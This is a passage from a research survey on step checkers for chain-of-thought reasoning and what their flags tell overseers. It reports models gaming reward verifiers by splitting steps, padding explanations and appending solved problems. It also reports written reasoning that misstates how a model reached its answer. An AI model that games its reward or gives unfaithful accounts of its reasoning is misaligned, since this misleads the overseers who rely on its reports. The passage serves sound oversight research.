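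Models can also exploit the rule that combines the step scores. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that split simple operations into many trivial steps when part of the reward was the average step score. Models put the whole solution into one step when the reward was divided by the number of steps. Others appended an unrelated problem that they had already solved, and the verifier graded that instead. With safeguards against these tricks, the same approach beat training on correct answers in competition mathematics.

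The clearest measurement comes from *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), which used a task where a program can compute an explanation's true score. The study trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked a request. One verifier used for training checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, without penalising irrelevant ones. Its score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67, because the model had learned to pad its explanations. One explanation from late in training cited eight facts when only three mattered. Training with the true score instead raised that score to 0.87.

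A checker that tests only validity has a similar weakness. Adding premises never makes a valid deduction invalid, so a model rewarded for valid steps could cite everything in the context to avoid leaving out a premise.

In the main experiments, verifiers that gave too much credit did 2.3 times as much damage as those that gave too little, for the same amount of ranking error. The direction of this difference held up in repeat runs, but the size of the damage didn't. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite a study of grade-school mathematics in which randomly rejecting good answers did more harm than randomly accepting bad ones. The two results are compatible if the main danger is predictable leniency, since a model can't learn to exploit random mistakes. Raising the threshold alone won't remove this danger, as the model that wrote one empty sentence shows.

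A stronger verifier can help. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained on medical questions with a weak verifier scored highest on an outside test at training step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A model trained with a stronger verifier was still improving when training ended. These verifiers graded answers against a list of criteria, so the result is only indirect evidence about step checkers.

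### Valid, right and faithful

Even a perfect step checker would determine only whether a chain's steps are valid. It would not determine whether the answer is right or whether the chain is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached the answer. Three chains about prime numbers show that validity, correctness and faithfulness can each occur without the other two.

| Written chain | How the model reached the answer | Valid? | Right? | Faithful? |
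|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Every odd number above 90 is prime, and 91 is an odd number above 90, so 91 is prime." | It copied a hint in the question | Yes | No | No |
| "97 is odd, so 97 is prime." | It remembered that 97 is prime | No | Yes | No |
| "91 is odd, so 91 is prime." | It used exactly this rule | No | No | Yes |

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) draws the same distinction. It instructs judges to treat flawed but genuine reasoning as faithful, and to treat a chain of correct steps as unfaithful if the steps played no part in producing the answer. However, it also lists abrupt jumps as a sign of unfaithfulness, so judges may confuse a badly argued chain with a misleading one.

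Some papers use "faithful" differently. *GRACE* (2026) calls a step unfaithful when the source text doesn't support it, which is closer to calling it unsound. Of the chains with at least one such step, 49.5% still reached the right answer, some because the model had the relevant fact stored and some because it corrected itself. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent association, across models and datasets, between right answers and faithfulness to the model's own process.

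### Illogical shortcuts in model-written mathematics

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for invalid steps that might also show a chain to be unfaithful. They used 215 problems from the Putnam competition whose answers are hard to guess, and six models from 2024 and early 2025. The procedure was:

1. Keep only the solutions with a right answer, to exclude most ordinary mistakes.
2. Split each solution into steps and have a model identify the ones that lead to the answer.
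3. Have Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning at length, answer eight yes-or-no questions about each of those steps.
4. Read by hand every solution with a step that matched the expected pattern on all eight.

To match, a step had to make an obviously invalid deduction that helped the model reach its answer. The solution also had to depend on the step, without retracting it, replacing it or admitting the fault. In one case, the problem was to find every n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the right answer, n = 1. But it tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that a careful examination had ruled out every n from 2 upwards, though the solution contains no such examination.

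| Model | Right answers | With a confirmed shortcut | Flagged by a newer judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 13 (18.8%) | 34.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 114 | 5 (4.4%) | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81 | 3 (3.7%) | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 172 | 2 (1.2%) | 9.9% |
| Qwen 72B | 41 or 51 | 10 (20–24%) | 43.1% |
| QwQ 32B | 115 | 1 (0.9%) | 16.5% |

The percentages for the last two models differ from the published 8.7% and 2.4%, which seem to come from dividing each count by the other model's number of right answers. The paper gives two figures for Qwen 72B's right answers. In each pair, the model that reasons at length had fewer shortcuts.

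The last column comes from a repeat with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, apparently without the manual reading. The two judges agreed on 98.3% of steps, but the newer one flagged far more solutions. Because nearly all steps are sound, two judges can agree on almost all of them and still give fault rates that differ several-fold. The ranking of model types is therefore more reliable than the rates.

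A bad step alone doesn't make a chain unfaithful, since the model might really have reasoned that badly. Arcuschin and colleagues reply that the stronger models recognise these steps as illogical when judging them in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 17 of its 21 confirmed shortcut steps but only 7% of its other steps. This shows that the model can spot the fault when asked, but not that it detected the fault while writing, since people also write things they would reject on rereading.

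### Later evidence linking bad steps to hidden routes

More direct evidence would show that the model had another way to reach the answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such evidence in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They studied solutions by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, some of which contained a miracle step, a sudden jump to the right result after reasoning that doesn't lead there. They then made the model answer the same problems with no written reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of problems with solutions that were flawed in other ways but still reached the right answer. This fits the idea that the model had memorised some answers and attached a derivation. But the researchers found only 21 miracle steps, so chance could explain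 much of the difference.

Training with a detailed marking scheme for each problem reduced miracle steps by 71%. That makes the written solutions better arguments, but the model may still be recalling answers and have learned to write proper derivations for them.

Shortcuts remain common in newer models. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,528 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 8.2% of its right answers by a shortcut, such as guessing a formula, compared with 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 44.1% for the much older GPT-4.1. On a sample labelled by experts, the paper's detector missed 39% of shortcuts and flagged 17% of clean solutions.

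Ren and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms in that sample, where 35% of solutions had shortcuts. If only 10% did, the same error rates would give about 4 misses and 15 false alarms per 100 solutions, so the lowest rates could be too high. (The detector flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, so its false alarm rate evidently varies.)

The study's definition of a shortcut also covers reasoning that is neither invalid nor unfaithful. One model, asked to find six consecutive primes with a given product, estimated their size and tested nearby numbers until it found six that worked. The study counts this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended method. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the search establishes the answer, and the model openly described what it was doing.

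### What a flag tells an overseer

A correct flag means that the written reasons don't support a conclusion. The answer may still be right, and the gap may be due to carelessness, a missing premise or reasoning that the model used but didn't write down. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for discounting a model's output than for certifying it.

An unflagged chain is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a misleading chain needn't contain a bad step. In another experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. When asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always answered no, reasoning correctly from their hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it also answered no in 63% of its replies, sometimes on the grounds that "south of"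 means little between continents. The first chain looks fine alone, and the inconsistency is visible only when the two are compared. The share of pairs with this kind of inconsistency ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini.

A flag is therefore most useful as a reason to test further. An overseer can reverse the question, ask for the answer without reasoning, or alter the flagged step and see whether the answer changes. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses the last idea to distinguish reasoning that produces an answer from reasoning added afterwards. The step's position also matters. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), earlier work found that models can keep writing long after settling on an answer. A bad step there reveals little about where the answer came from.

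These checks require the overseer to have the model's actual reasoning. Terse reasoning leaves out more premises, so a detector either raises more false alarms or fills the gaps itself and misses more faults. If another model rewrites or summarises the chain, a flag applies to the new text. A summary can create a non sequitur by dropping a premise such as "the café belongs to the museum", or remove one by adding that premise. When a model reasons in internal activations instead of words, a step checker has nothing to read, so the absence of flags is not evidence about whether the reasoning is sound.
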